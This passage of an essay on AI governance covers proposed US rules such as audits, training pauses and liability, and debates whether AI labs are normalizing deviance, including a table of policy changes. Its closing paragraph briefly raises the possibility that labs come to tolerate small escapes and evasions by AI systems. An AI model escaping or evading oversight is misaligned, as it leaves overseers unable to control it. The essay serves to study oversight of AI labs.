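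Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked Congress for rules that would directly affect the pace of AI development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes proposals for mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, outside evaluators working inside each lab, and a government power to block training or releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring each lab to prove its safeguards before the next step. Eleven weeks after the September essay, the United States had passed no new law in response.

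David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation against smaller ones. He has a point about fixed costs, since audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales and all the revenue of one with $20 million. Congress could answer much of this objection by exempting models below some level of capability, but the rules would then miss small models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry safety advocates.

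The government may still add its own binding duties. Jay Clayton heads a federal task force on AI that is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due by early February 2027. Clayton also insists that developers are responsible when their products break into other people's systems. If courts agreed, developers would bear more of the external cost and have more reason to keep their buffers. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay out more than it owns.

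### Are the laboratories normalizing deviance?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) argues that AI developers are predisposed to drift toward failure in the way Vaughan described at NASA. It identifies four causes in past disasters and says all four are present in AI development. Commercial pressure shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution. Past success gives false reassurance. Large organisations unintentionally keep safety information from the people who need it. Outside oversight loses its independence.

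They compare AI developers with Boeing to illustrate the loss of independent oversight. Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had given the software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. AI developers likewise write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies.

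The comparison with the FAA only partly holds. The FAA had decades of independent authority to lose, whereas oversight of AI is weak mainly because governments have barely built it. Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI embryonic. Outside evaluators also now see more of OpenAI's systems than they once did.

Barkett and colleagues also chose their three cases from thoroughly investigated disasters, so the cases can't show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. They concede this, and add that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies would look much the same if companies were learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether such changes follow new information about safety, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to normalization. The table applies this test to the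 changes described above.

| Change | Effect on the margin | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Smaller, unless automation made up for it | Disputed: competition or better tools |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Smaller under some conditions | The possible conduct of competitors |
| Anthropic's conditional promise, February 2026 | Smaller | Competition, by its own account |
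| Pauses at both companies, August and September 2026 | Larger for some weeks | Safety incidents |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Larger | Results of safety tests |
| Anthropic's delayed training, November 2026 | Larger until at least January | Its own view of its safeguards |

Both processes appear to be at work. The companies loosened their promises with competitors in mind, but they also acted more cautiously when they learned of dangers. The changes to written policy had no end date, while most of the added caution consisted of pauses of a few weeks. Cook and Rasmussen saw something similar in hospitals, where a bad accident pushes practice sharply back toward safety and the limit of accepted practice then gradually moves outward again.

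Six changes that made the news are a small and biased sample, and timing alone would prove little even with more of them. If rivals release important models every three weeks on average, about three-quarters of all dates fall within a month after a release, so most policy changes will seem to follow one even if the two are unrelated. Researchers would have to compare loosened policies with tightened ones and with periods when nothing changed.

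Anthropic's decision in February also doesn't fit the concept well. Vaughan's engineers came to accept damage without noticing that their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic announced that it was changing its standard and explained why, so critics could dispute the change at once. Shorter testing is a better candidate for normalization, because a schedule can lose a few days with each release and shrink from months to a week without anyone deciding to cut it that far.

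The pauses don't refute Barkett and colleagues either. NASA also stopped flights for problems it recognised as a clear threat, but it lost *Challenger* to a problem it had come to accept. How developers treat small escapes and evasions that do no visible harm would be more revealing. If each lab published every such event and what it required before work resumed, outsiders could see whether the lab was starting to accept behaviour that would have stopped its training in 2026.
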